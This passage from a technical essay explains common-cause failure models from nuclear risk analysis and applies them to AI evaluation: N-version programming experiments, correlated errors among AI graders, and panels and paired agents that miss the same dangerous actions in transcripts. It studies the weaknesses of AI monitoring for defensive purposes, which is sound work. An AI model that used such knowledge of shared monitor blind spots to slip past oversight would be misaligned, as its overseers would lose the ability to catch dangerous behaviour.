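For the same two pumps, Q is 0.01. If β is 0.1, each pump has a 0.009 probability of failing independently, so the probability that both do is 0.009 squared, or 0.000081. The probability that a shared cause disables both is 0.001. The total is about 0.0011, roughly 11 times the 0.0001 an analyst would get by treating all failures as independent.

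The shared term here accounts for 93% of the total. With these pumps, a β of just under 1% would be enough to make the two terms equal. The shared term is even more dominant when the pumps are more reliable. If Q falls from 0.01 to 0.001, the independent term shrinks by a factor of 100 but the shared term only by a factor of 10, so shared causes then account for more than 99% of the total.

For the same reason, adding identical pumps soon stops helping:

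| Number of pumps | All fail, if independent | All fail, if β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.001081 |
| 3 | 0.000001 | 0.001001 |
| 4 | 0.00000001 | 0.001000 |

The second pump cuts the risk by 89%, the third by 7% and the fourth by less than 0.1%. The risk can't fall below βQ however many pumps the plant buys, so redundancy makes the system at most 1/β times (here, ten times) as reliable as one pump. Halving β would cut the risk of the two-pump system by 45%. A plant that can afford only one improvement should usually reduce what its two pumps have in common rather than buy a third.

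The beta factor also changes what engineers should conclude after a failure. If an operator finds one pump broken and doesn't know why, the chance that the other is broken too is 0.001081/0.01, or about 11%, rather than the usual 1%. *Common Cause Failures in PSA Applications* (Bäckström, He and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to handle this in RiskSpectrum, the risk software their company makes. The analyst can leave the second pump's failure probability unchanged, treat that pump as certainly broken, or use the conditional probability. Leaving the probability unchanged is right if the fault is known to affect only one pump. In the version that plants use for day-to-day risk monitoring, operators can also justify this choice by testing the second pump and recording that it works.

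### Groups of three or more

The beta-factor model assumes that a shared failure affects every component in a group. This is always true of two pumps, but with three, a shared cause might disable only two. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model, Component-Specific Priors* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the US nuclear regulator's database contains 405 common-cause events from 1997 to 2020, of which only 69 (17%) were complete. These figures somewhat overstate the case against the model, because the other 83% include events in which every component in the group deteriorated without fully failing.

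The beta factor model treats every shared failure as total, so it can understate the risk when a reactor needs two of its three pumps for cooling. It leaves out shared failures that disable only a pair of pumps, and three pumps make three different pairs. The model is cautious if one pump is enough to cool the reactor.

Suppose a plant's records contain 94 failure events in groups of three identical pumps. In 90 events one pump failed, in two events two pumps failed, and in two events all three failed. That makes 90 + 4 + 6 = 100 pump failures. Ten of these were shared, so β is 0.1. Q is again 0.01, and mechanics test all three pumps on the same day.

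#### The multiple Greek letter model

This model keeps β and adds another parameter for each extra component. If a pump has failed, β is the probability that the cause also disabled at least one other. The next parameter, *γ*, is the probability that the cause disabled at least two others, given that it disabled at least one. A group of four needs a third parameter, *δ*.

Six of the ten shared pump failures happened in triple failures, so γ is 0.6. The model then gives three probabilities:

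- a particular pump fails alone: Q₁ = (1 − β)Q = 0.009
- a particular pair fails from a shared cause: Q₂ = ½β(1 − γ)Q = 0.0002
- all three fail from a shared cause: Q₃ = βγQ = 0.0006

The ½ is there because each pump belongs to two pairs. As a check, Q₁ + 2Q₂ + Q₃ = 0.01, which is the total failure probability of one pump.

All three pumps can fail from one failure shared by all three, from a failure shared by two and a separate failure of the third, or from three separate failures. The probability that all three fail is about Q₃ + 3Q₁Q₂ + Q₁³. The probability that at least two fail is about Q₃ + 3Q₂ + 3Q₁².

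| Model | All three fail | At least two fail |
|---|---|---|
| Independence | 0.000001 | 0.0003 |
| Beta factor | 0.00100 | 0.00124 |
| Multiple Greek letter | 0.00061 | 0.00144 |

The beta-factor model overstates the first risk by about 65% and understates the second by about 14%. These errors are small compared with the error from assuming independence, which understates the first risk by a factor of about 600, so the beta-factor model is often good enough for a rough estimate.

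#### The alpha-factor model

The alpha-factor model counts events instead of failed components. The parameter αₖ is the fraction of failure events in which exactly *k* components fail. In the example, α₁ is 90/94, or 0.957, while α₂ and α₃ are both 2/94, or 0.021. For a group of *m* components, the probability that a particular set of *k* fails from a shared cause is:

Qₖ = [k / C(m − 1, k − 1)] × (αₖ / αₜ) × Q

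Here αₜ = α₁ + 2α₂ + 3α₃ + ..., and C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose the other k − 1 failed components. In the example, αₜ is 100/94, so Q₃ = 3 × (2/100) × 0.01 = 0.0006. The other two probabilities also match those from the Greek letters, because both models describe the same records.

The two kinds of parameter are easy to confuse. In this example, 10% of pump failures are shared, but only 4% of failure events are, because one event can include several failures. Using 0.04 as β would understate the shared risk by more than half.

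Alpha factors have become the usual choice in practice, mainly because they are easier to estimate. Each event adds one to a single count, whereas a triple failure adds three entries to the counts behind the Greek letters, and these entries are not independent. Troffaes and colleagues point out that engineers usually have plenty of data on how often one component fails but very little on joint failures, and that this model has the further advantage of keeping the well-known number separate from the poorly known ones.

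#### The binomial failure rate model

The models so far describe how often shared failures happen, but not how. The binomial failure rate model imagines that shocks, such as floods or bad batches of oil, strike the whole group. A lethal shock disables every component. In a nonlethal shock, each component fails with probability *p*, independently of the others. The model has four parameters: *p*, the probability *μ* of a nonlethal shock, the probability *ω* of a lethal shock, and the probability of an ordinary independent failure. For three components:

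Q₂ = μp²(1 − p)

Q₃ = μp³ + ω

The values p = 0.5, μ = 0.0016 and ω = 0.0004, with an independent failure probability of 0.0088, reproduce the example exactly. Other values do too, because the records provide only three numbers for four parameters. To estimate p, engineers would have to know which single failures came from shocks. With p = 0.5, three in eight nonlethal shocks disable only one pump, which looks like an independent failure, and one in eight disables no pumps and may leave no record.

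The model needs only these four parameters for a group of any size, so it can make predictions for groups larger than those in the records. A fourth pump in the example would reduce the probability that a shock disables every pump from 0.0006 to 0.0005. More pumps would bring it closer to 0.0004, the probability of a lethal shock, but never below it. These predictions assume that pumps fail independently of one another in a nonlethal shock. That assumption is wrong if, for example, the shock is bad oil and two of the pumps got more of it than the others.

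### Starting values and staggered tests

An analyst who has no data yet can start with a screening value, a deliberately high estimate that shows whether shared failures matter enough to study further. For two components where only one needs to work, NUREG/CR-5485 gives a screening value of 0.10 if staff test both at the same time and 0.05 if they stagger the tests.

The lower value reflects how long a shared fault can stay hidden. Suppose operators test each of two standby pumps every 30 days, and corrosion disables both pumps on some random day between tests. If they test both pumps on the same day, the fault stays hidden for 15 days on average. If they alternate, testing one pump or the other every 15 days, the average is 7.5 days. An emergency is then half as likely to occur while both pumps are broken. Alternating the tests doesn't shorten the time an independent fault stays hidden,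 because operators still test each pump only every 30 days.

The formulas reflect the same difference. If the records for pairs of pumps contain 90 single failures and five double failures, β is 10/100, or 0.10, and α₂ is 5/95, or 0.053. The probability of a shared failure is βQ when staff test both pumps together and α₂Q, about half as much, when they stagger the tests.

The benefit depends on mechanics checking the other pump as soon as one fails its test. If they repair only the first one, the shared fault may stay in the second until its own test. The test also has to be able to reveal the fault. If the wrong oil makes a pump seize after an hour, a five-minute test won't find it on any schedule.

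Staggering can also reduce the coupling, just as servicing the pumps a month apart does. Bäckström and colleagues would like the calculations to also use the actual test dates, because a test passed two weeks ago is better evidence against a shared fault than one passed two months ago. Their software does not yet do this for monitoring, which makes its estimates conservative.

### The IEC 61508 checklist

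IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant, offers a way to estimate β for a particular design. Engineers work through a checklist and score points for defences against shared failures. The questions cover physical separation, diversity, the maturity of the design, analysis of past failures, staff training and control of the environment, among other things. Automatic checks that find faults quickly can earn extra credit. The total score then determines β:

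| Score | β for the control logic | β for sensors and valves |
|---|---|---|
| 120 or more | 0.5% | 1% |
| 70 to 119 | 1% | 2% |
| 45 to 69 | 2% | 5% |
| Below 45 | 5% | 10% |

For larger groups, the standard multiplies β by a correction factor. The factor is 0.5 if one component out of three is enough and 1.5 if two out of three must work. In the pump example, the ratios of shared risk to βQ are 0.6 and 1.2, so the standard's corrections go in the right direction. *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, course material by Rausand and Lundteigen, includes a general version of this approach, the multiple beta-factor model.

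The checklist's best feature is that it connects β to things an engineer can change. Moving one of two sensors into another room earns points on the checklist but doesn't change a screening value of 0.10. However, the points come from expert judgement, and β changes sharply from one score band to the next. One extra point can move a set of sensors from 69 to 70 and lower β from 5% to 2%, which removes 60% of the calculated shared risk even though the sensors have hardly changed.

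### Estimates from failure records

Failure records, where they exist, are better evidence than a checklist. American nuclear plants report equipment failures to an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Idaho National Laboratory reviews these reports and those that plants send to the regulator, and enters the common-cause failures in the regulator's database. Analysts assign each event one of 16 causes and one of 11 coupling factors.

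Many events don't fit into a count of one, two or three failures. If one pump fails and an inspection finds that the other was badly worn, the analyst may be unsure whether the second would have started. The coding rules allow a split, such as half a single failure and half a double failure. Analysts also adjust events for the size of the group. A double failure at a plant with two pumps is evidence about a plant with four, but the analyst has to estimate whether the same cause would have disabled the third and fourth. The usual method uses the probability *p* from the binomial model.

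The resulting estimates can be much lower than the screening values. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, Ma and colleagues give a general α₂ of 0.0107 in groups of two. If staff test the pumps together, this corresponds to a β of about 0.02, which is a fifth of the screening value.

Failures of three or four components at once are so rare that the records often contain none. To avoid an estimate of zero, analysts combine the records with a prior, an estimate they make before looking at the data. If αₖ has a prior value of tₖ, and *s* is the number of events that the prior counts for, the new estimate is:

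estimated αₖ = (nₖ + s × tₖ) / (N + s)

Here nₖ is the number of recorded events with *k* failures, and *N* is the total number of failure events. Troffaes and colleagues give an example with four components and 36 events, of which 35 were single failures and one was a double. If an analyst expects 0.5% of events to disable all four components and gives that opinion the weight of ten events, the estimate of α₄ is 0.001. With the same data, a uniform prior, which treats every number of failures as equally likely, gives an estimate of 0.025, which is 23 times as high.

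They call this variation "somewhat alarming". The comparison is a bit unfair, since the uniform prior implies that a quarter of all failures disable all four pumps, which no pump engineer believes. But more reasonable priors also give different results. If the analyst keeps the expectation of 0.5% but gives it the weight of one event instead of ten, α₄ falls to about 0.00014, an eighth of the first estimate. Troffaes and colleagues suggest calculating with a range of priors and reporting the highest and lowest results. This is less convenient than a single number, but it shows how much the result depends on the analyst's choice of prior.

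### What engineers dispute

The shortage of data is getting worse because plants now have fewer failures. According to Ma and colleagues, the American database recorded 32.8 common-cause events a year between 1997 and 2001, but only 3.3 a year between 2017 and 2020. Only two events in the later period were complete failures. The laboratory estimates the parameters from the most recent 15 years, so the early years, which had more events, drop out and the prior has more and more influence. Ma and colleagues think a new method may be necessary.

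They also show why combining all components to get more data is risky. Separate priors for each type of component gave values 40–70% lower than the general priors for pumps and generators, 20–100% higher for valves, and two to three times higher for strainers, which keep debris out of cooling water. It makes sense that strainers do worst, since one storm can wash debris into all of them. The laboratory plans to use the separate priors in its next update.

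#### Separating the causes

A more controversial proposal is to calculate separate alpha factors for different causes. When the regulator judges how serious a plant's mistake was, it estimates how likely the mistake was to disable other equipment too. The nuclear industry has complained that the ordinary alpha factor used in this estimate includes causes unrelated to the case, such as floods when the mistake was a technician's error.

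The causal alpha-factor model therefore divides failures into five groups by cause: component, design, environment, human and other. α₂ can differ greatly between groups. For motor-driven pumps that fail to start, it is 0.0347 for environmental causes and 0.0194 for human ones, compared with 0.0107 overall.

Wishart, Kiper and Beckton (2026), in *Review of the Causal Alpha Factor Method*, doubt that the records can support such distinctions. They work for EPRI, a research institute that power companies fund, and for the reactor manufacturer Westinghouse. One of their main objections is that the database allows only one cause per event. They cite a pump that failed because of humidity after steam from a leak filled the room. Maintenance staff had not sealed the pump's control cabinet properly. Classifying this as an environmental or a human failure is partly a matter of judgment, but the choice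 changes the alpha factor.

Analysts also classify the same failure differently in different records. In one case, the entry for a common-cause event gave the cause as a construction or installation error, while the entries for the two individual failures gave it as an inadequate procedure. The database has about 438 failures with unknown causes among independent events but only two among common-cause events. This is probably because analysts investigate a shared failure until they find a cause and don't try as hard with a single one, rather than because unknown causes are that much less likely to cause shared failures.

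The results are very uncertain. Engineers express this uncertainty as an error factor, typically the ratio of the 95th percentile to the median. About a quarter of the entries in the causal dataset have an error factor above 20, and 5% have one above 10,000. Wishart and colleagues would drop every entry with an error factor above 20 and ask experts for an estimate instead.

Power companies might benefit if the regulator calculated lower risks, so EPRI's criticism deserves some caution. But not all of it serves that interest, and the method's own developers agree with much of it. Ma and colleagues prefer the factors for each type of component to the causal factors, which they consider more uncertain.

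EPRI's proposal for extreme environmental stress, such as debris that clogs a cooling-water intake, is more debatable. For these events, α₂ is 0.219, about ten times the average. Wishart and colleagues want to remove them from the alpha factors and model them as consequences of the storm or other event that caused them. This is more realistic, because such failures don't occur at random. But it would lower the estimates for everything else, so it is safe only if the plant's model includes the storms and other causes.

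#### Unequal components

The standard models also assume that every component in a group is equally reliable, so the NRC's 2025 guidance groups components by their pooled failure data. This usually puts a plant's backup diesel generators in a separate group from the extra generator it keeps for a total blackout. In effect, the model then treats the extra generator as independent of the others. The guidance acknowledges that this understates the risk, because the same people may maintain all of them in similar conditions.

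The regulator's models also leave out shared failures between different systems, even if those systems contain the same type of valve or circuit breaker, because including them would create groups too large for the available data. Models of sites with several reactors can instead overstate shared failures. Some put generators from different reactors in one group and use parameters from generators at a single reactor, which probably exaggerates how closely the grouped generators are linked. In some of the regulator's assessments, these shared generator failures were the largest contributor to the risk.

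Bäckström and colleagues propose returning to the older basic parameter model, in which the analyst gives each combination of failures its own probability. Two generators of the same make could then have a stronger link with each other than with a third. This solves the mathematical problem, but the analyst has to estimate even more parameters, and the records barely contain enough data for the simpler models.

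### Why software is harder

These models are harder to apply to software because software failures are not random in the way hardware failures are. Identical copies of a program contain the same bugs, so they will normally all fail when given an input that triggers one, and β for that bug is close to 1.

The IEC 61508 checklist doesn't solve this, because it covers only shared hardware failures. Suppose a digital controller fails once in 1,000 demands, half the time because of a random hardware fault and half the time because of a bug. Even if the hardware faults are independent, β for the whole controller is 0.5, five times the highest value in the checklist, so adding a second identical controller would only halve the risk.

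Staggered testing is also less useful. If a bug has been in both copies from the start and the test doesn't trigger it, both copies will pass on any schedule. Staggering the updates would help more, because a new bug would reach one copy before the other.

Past failures are also a poor guide to future ones. Developers normally fix the bugs they find, so the old failure rate applies to an earlier version of the program. The rate also depends on how people use the program. A bug that appears only in unusually long runs may cause no failures until users start doing longer runs, and then it may cause them every day.

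If one digital control system fails and disables equipment in several other systems, Ma and colleagues recommend showing this connection explicitly in the plant's model instead of including it in an alpha factor. The fault tree for three AI tests treated the shared harness in the same way. A beta factor is more useful for links that nobody has identified.

The other problem is that redundant channels may fail together because they run the same software. In 2024 the NRC asked Idaho National Laboratory to explore whether operating experience could provide reliability and common-cause parameters for digital equipment, and the work was unfinished when Ma and colleagues wrote their paper. Having different teams write the software for each channel is an obvious defence, but how far this lowers β depends on whether the teams make the same mistakes.

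## Whether separately built tests and graders fail independently

In the 1970s, software engineers proposed N-version programming to protect critical systems from bugs. Several teams each write a program from the same specification without consulting each other, a computer runs all the programs on each input, and the system uses the majority answer. If three programs each fail on one input in 1,000 and their failures are independent, two or more will fail together on only about three inputs in a million (3 × 0.001²). AI testers make a similar assumption of independence when an outside firm builds its own version of a developer's test, or when several AI models grade the same answer.

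### The Knight and Leveson experiment

Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two universities, in Virginia and California, wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data, checks 15 conditions and decides whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. An earlier experiment had exposed ambiguities in the specification, so the researchers could fix them. The students were not allowed to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases, because a common set could have removed the same faults from all of them.

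The researchers then ran the 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had tested much more heavily. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 were correct on more than 99.9% of inputs. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two programs failed together. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on only about 126 inputs. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

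One program from Virginia and one from California failed together on 325 inputs, when chance would have produced about two. The students had made some of the same mistakes without ever meeting. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a straight line by calculating the angle at one of them, which will be 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. About half of the faults in the experiment involved two or more programs. One possible explanation is that debugging removes unusual mistakes and leaves common ones.

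Voting still helped. According to the researchers' later figures, the average program failed on about one input in 1,400, and a voting group of three failed on one in 25,000. If the failures had been independent, a group of three would have failed on about one in a million.

#### The critics and the reply

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, who helped invent N-version programming, and his former students. They objected that the programmers were students taking a course, that 200 test cases were too few for critical software, and that the problem was too small to allow much variety.

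Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, pointed out that the UCLA experiments had also used students, and that the UCLA programs had failed more often than their own wherever UCLA had published failure rates. The 200 test cases were only an entry requirement, since Knight and Leveson's students had already tested their own programs. The specification for UCLA's largest experiment was 64 pages long and Knight and Leveson's was six, but much of the extra length prescribed algorithms and data structures, which probably left the UCLA programmers less room to write different programs.

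The best answer to the critics came from a repeat experiment led by NASA, in which teams at four universities wrote 20 programs using a method close to the one Avizienis recommended. The group that analysed the results, which included one of the critics, also found that the programs did not fail independently.

Another objection concerned what counts as a failure. If two of three programs give different wrong answers, there is no majority, so the system can at least detect that something is wrong. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that has to keep working has failed if it produces no answer. This dispute hardly matters for AI graders that can only pass or fail a response, because any two that are wrong about the same response will give the same verdict.

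Knight and Leveson concluded that, for the problem they studied, calculations that assume independence overestimate reliability. They did not claim that voting was useless, and they warned that the result might not extend to other programs.

#### The same experiment with AI agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the original specification to five AI coding agents, which used 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 acceptance tests. At least two of these 48 programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected by chance.

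The ratio is lower than in 1986, but largely because one program with 10,469 failures raised the number expected by chance. Most of the other failures came from a mistake in checking whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many agents calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can contain them if they form an obtuse triangle.

Majority voting in groups of three reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, the groups that failed did so on about 416 inputs on average, and none on more than 419. Nearly all of the remaining failures therefore seem to come from one set of inputs that many programs got wrong. Voting removed the effect of the very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures, but could not correct a mistake that two members of a group shared.

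### Why some inputs are hard for everyone

Programs can fail together even if their authors have nothing in common, because some inputs are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, described this with a function, *θ*(x), which is the share of all the programs that people might write to a specification that would fail on input x. If someone picks two of these programs at random and runs both on a random input, then:

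P(one program fails) = mean of θ

P(both fail) = mean of θ² = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The two programs fail independently on any given input, each with probability θ, so the chance that both fail on it is θ². Averaged over all inputs, this chance is the mean of θ², which exceeds the square of the mean of θ by the variance of θ. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise, one program's failure suggests that the input was hard, which makes it more likely that the other program failed too.

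Suppose that AI graders read equal numbers of short and long transcripts. A typical grader misses 2% of the dangerous actions in short transcripts and 18% in long ones, for an average of 10%. If two such graders failed independently overall, they would both miss 1% of the dangerous actions. If they instead fail independently only within each length, they both miss 0.04% in short transcripts and 3.24% in long ones, for an average of 1.64%.

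On hard cases, a panel can do worse than a single grader. If 60% of graders would get a case wrong, a majority vote of three is wrong 65% of the time, and a majority vote of nine is wrong 73% of the time. Adding graders helps only on cases that most of them judge correctly.

#### Different methods with different weaknesses

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that all the programs come from the same population, so the same inputs tend to be hard for all of them. Littlewood and Miller (1989) considered programs written by deliberately different methods, each with its own difficulty function. The probability that both fail becomes:

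P(both fail) = mean of (θ₁ × θ₂) = (mean of θ₁) × (mean of θ₂) + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

The covariance is negative if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. Two programs built by these methods fail together less often than independent programs would. Suppose the second grader in the example instead misses 18% of dangerous actions in short transcripts and 2% in long ones. Then 0.36% of dangerous actions get past both graders in either kind of transcript.

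| | Short transcripts | Long transcripts | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One grader misses | 2% | 18% | 10% |
| Two with the same weakness both miss | 0.04% | 3.24% | 1.64% |
| Two with opposite weaknesses both miss | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |

Weaknesses this neatly opposed are probably rare, but the theory is encouraging even without them. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* notes that Eckhardt and Lee's result is the worst case, so using two different methods should not make joint failures more likely than using one method twice, at least if the methods are equally good.

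The decision rule also matters. Littlewood and Miller found the best way to divide different methods among programs for certain systems that work as long as one program does, but found no similarly simple rule for systems that need two programs out of three. A developer that treats a model as dangerous if any test finds a dangerous ability uses the first kind of system to prevent false passes, while a panel of three graders that decides by majority vote uses the second.

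#### Why the benefit is hard to measure

*Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) concluded that design diversity clearly brings some gain in reliability, but that researchers disagree about how much, and that any particular system is difficult to assess. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli) argued that experiments cannot establish independence for software that must almost never fail, because failures would be too rare for any practical amount of testing to show whether they coincide.

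AI graders are easier to study because they make mistakes on at least several percent of cases, so a few hundred cases with known answers can reveal how often two graders err together. Complete tests of dangerous abilities are harder to study, as aircraft software is. Measuring how often two tests both miss a dangerous model would require running both on many models already known to be dangerous.

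### How many graders a panel is worth

Testers often use several AI models as graders, hoping their mistakes will cancel out. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed panels of small models from different developers, such as one each from Cohere, Anthropic and OpenAI. The mistakes cancel out only to the extent that they are independent, which testers can measure with a formula from survey statistics.

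Suppose each of *n* graders makes mistakes with variance *σ*², and the correlation between any two graders' mistakes is *ρ*. If *ρ* is 0, the mistakes are unrelated, and if it is 1, the graders always err together. The variance of their average mistake has *n* terms for the individual graders and *n*(*n* − 1) terms for the pairs:

variance of the average = [nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ²] / n² = (σ²/n) × [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

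The average of *m* independent graders would have a variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal and solving for *m* gives the effective number of graders:

effective number = n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

As *n* grows, this approaches 1/ρ. If ρ is 0.5, for example, no number of graders is worth more than two.

#### The nine-judge study

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured ρ for nine AI graders from seven model families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, the graders had to decide whether one sentence followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer for each pair was the majority opinion of 100 people.

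The average correlation between the nine graders was 0.391, so they were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent graders. The first five were already equivalent to 1.96, so the other four added only 0.22. Adding more graders with the same average correlation would never raise the total above about 2.6.

The panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member. Kohli estimated that independent graders with the same individual weaknesses would have reached about 94%. All nine graders were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors were independent. Unanimous verdicts were still wrong 9.1% of the time, a serious problem for a tester who treats unanimity as proof.

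Using graders from different developers made surprisingly little difference. The correlation between graders' mistakes was about 0.44 within the same family and 0.39 across families. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most similar mistakes of any pair, at 0.60. Asking the graders to reason before answering slightly reduced the effective number, to 1.94.

The answer key may explain some of the correlation. If most of the 100 people misread a sentence, or the sentence is ambiguous, several graders could give the same defensible answer and all count as wrong. But on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67. It was 1.99 in a separate test where the graders chose the better of two responses, which is closer to what graders do in AI evaluations. None of these tasks involved reading long transcripts of an agent's actions, so the figure for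 safety tests could be higher or lower.

Kohli also estimated that ten people would be worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes. The calculation draws opinions at random for each item, so the ten simulated people share little except item difficulty. This illustrates Eckhardt and Lee's theory, because difficulty alone reduces ten votes to about half as many independent ones. But the comparison favours people, because the answer key doesn't count a mistake as an error if most people make it.

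### Shared errors across many models

The effective number depends only on pairs of graders. This is enough to calculate the variance of an average, but it does not determine how often every grader fails at once. Suppose three graders each miss half of all cases, and any two of them both miss a quarter. Two quite different patterns fit this description:

- In a quarter of cases all three miss, and in the rest exactly one does.
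- In a quarter of cases nobody misses, and in the rest exactly two do.

The correlation between any two graders is zero in both patterns, but all three miss the same quarter of the cases in one pattern and never miss the same case in the other. A tester worried about false passes needs to measure directly how often the graders fail together.

*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) studied shared errors in 67 models from 21 providers. On 330 mathematics problems, all 67 models were wrong on 17, or 5.2%. A statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted about 2%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3% to 8%. Some of the 17 may also have had faulty answer keys, as in FrontierMath, in which case the test, not the models, would have caused the shared failures on those problems.

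All the models failed together more often on other tasks, at a rate of 7.9% on programming problems and 12.7% on difficult science questions without multiple-choice options. Multiple choice can hide a shared gap in knowledge, because with 67 models at least one is likely to guess correctly. However, a panel of AI models graded the free-form science answers, so the graders' shared mistakes might account for part of the 12.7%.

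As in the nine-judge study, the developer mattered less than one might expect. On a mix of tasks, Chen found a correlation of 0.53 between models from the same family and 0.46 between models from different families. On a harder set of questions, the correlations were 0.40 and 0.38.

Better models may not solve this problem. Chen describes a 2025 study of more than 350 models in which Kim and colleagues found that models' errors became more correlated as their accuracy rose. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) reports a similar finding by Goel and colleagues, who argued that it weakens the case for using AI models to oversee other models. A plausible explanation is that good models no longer make careless mistakes on easy questions, so their remaining errors concentrate on the same hard ones.

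Graders can share a preference as well as a gap in ability. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), models from four families compared pairs of answers. After allowing for answer quality, graders favoured their own family's answers by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two answers had a much larger effect, reversing the verdict in 55% of cases. These were fairly old open-weight models, and the best current ones may do better. Adding a grader from another family would not help much with a bias towards whichever answer comes first, but asking every grader twice, once in each order, would reveal it.

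### Pairs of agents

Agents that share a model can fail together even more often than graders that share one. In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) ran 18,000 missions in which one AI agent handed its work to another. Ordinary software checked whether each agent had followed its rules, so no AI grader could add errors.

When both agents used the same small Mistral model, both failed on 90% of the missions in which either did. Their failures had a correlation of 0.916, so by the formula above the two agents were equivalent to only 1.04 independent ones. Companies that have one copy of a model review another copy's work therefore get much less protection than they would if the agents failed independently.

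Replacing the second agent's model with a different one significantly reduced the association, in this arrangement and in two others. As a control, the researchers kept one pair of agents unchanged throughout, and the association between those two did not change significantly in any of 15 comparisons. This makes it more likely that the change of model caused the reduction. Choosing the two different models from different vendors brought no significant further reduction, although the researchers had predicted that it would.

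Some of the joint failures may be cascades, because the second agent received the first one's work. The coding experiment avoids this problem, since its agents never saw each other's programs. Ron and colleagues compared pairs of programs that both had at least one failure. Among pairs by the same coding agent, 34 of 52 (65%) failed on exactly the same inputs. Among pairs by different agents, the figure was slightly lower, at 87 of 158 (55%). Failures were not positively correlated in 50 of those 158 pairs, so it is possible to find agents with different weaknesses. Testers have to measure which agents these are, because an agent's developer is a poor predictor of its weaknesses.

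### What diversity buys

When adding a second grader, independent errors can matter more than accuracy. Suppose the first grader misses 10% of dangerous actions. If the second also misses 10%, and their errors have the correlation of 0.39 from the nine-judge study, both will miss 4.5%. If the second misses 40% but its errors are independent of the first's, both will miss only 4%. Dung and Mai (2026) make a similar argument about methods for making AI models safe in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*. They think researchers should often prefer a less reliable method if it fails in different circumstances from the methods already in use.

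This benefit depends on the tester investigating whenever either grader raises an alarm. If two graders each independently raise false alarms on 5% of harmless transcripts, the tester will have to investigate almost 10% of them.

Each kind of diversity protects against different faults. The table below is partly based on Ghanem's list of what two AI systems can share, from training data to specifications.

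| Change | Faults it protects against | What usually stays shared |
|---|---|---|
| Another model from the same developer | Weaknesses of one model | Training data, training methods and a preference for the developer's own models |
| A model from another vendor | One vendor's training methods and hosting | Public training data and hard cases |
| Another task author | Wrong answer keys, unclear prompts and one person's idea of the danger | Harness, sandbox, endpoint and grader |
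| A separately written harness | Bugs and limits in one harness | Specification, endpoint and any common library |
| A deterministic check | Mistakes in how AI models interpret a transcript | The definition of success, and the logs |

The evidence for using a grader from another vendor is weak, although it is the most obvious choice. Using different task authors probably helps more, because a wrong answer key or a misleading prompt affects every model and every grader. Each author must have their own understanding of the danger. Knight and Leveson describe an earlier experiment that used three specifications, each in a different formal or informal language. One person wrote all three, so any misunderstanding that person had could have ended up in all of them.

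A deterministic check is software that applies a fixed rule, such as searching for the flag or looking for a connection to an outside address. It can't misread a transcript the way an AI model can, so it works well alongside an AI grader. But it covers only what somebody thought to specify, and it can have bugs. Chen at first used software that took the answer from the first letter it found in a response. Correcting this changed one model's measured accuracy by 26 percentage points.

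Some shared failures will always remain, since two reviewers with no components in common can still miss the same hard cases, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out. An inventory of shared software therefore gives an upper limit on how much correlation a tester could remove by replacing parts.

#### The cost in money

Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) notes that a major obstacle to N-version programming was that writing *N* programs costs about *N* times as much as writing one. AI coding agents have made the extra programs much cheaper. But the circle mistake suggests that two harnesses written by agents from the same description could contain the same bug.

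In AI testing, the cost of a second test or grader depends mostly on whether the tester has to run the model again. Two graders can read the same transcript, so adding one costs only the extra grading. A second harness or sandbox needs new runs, which can be expensive, as when ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses. A tester with a limited budget could add a deterministic check to every run and repeat only a small sample of runs in a separate harness.

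#### The cost in comparability

Awuni and colleagues found that the choice of graders on a panel altered 18.5% of the comparisons between answers, relative to a panel with all four families equally represented. If a developer tests one model with one panel and its successor with another, some of the apparent difference between the models may come from the graders.

Choosing models for diversity rather than performance can also make a panel less accurate. *JudgeMoE* (2026) compared two panels of three small models. The panel required to include three different families did worse than the one chosen for its performance, which included two models from Google's Gemma family.

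A tester can avoid much of this conflict by keeping one grader fixed to compare models and using a very different second grader only to find possible mistakes. Some older safety systems used pairs of programs in this way. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the wing's slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if their outputs differed by too much for too long. In a Swedish railway system, a disagreement between the two programs turned the signals red.

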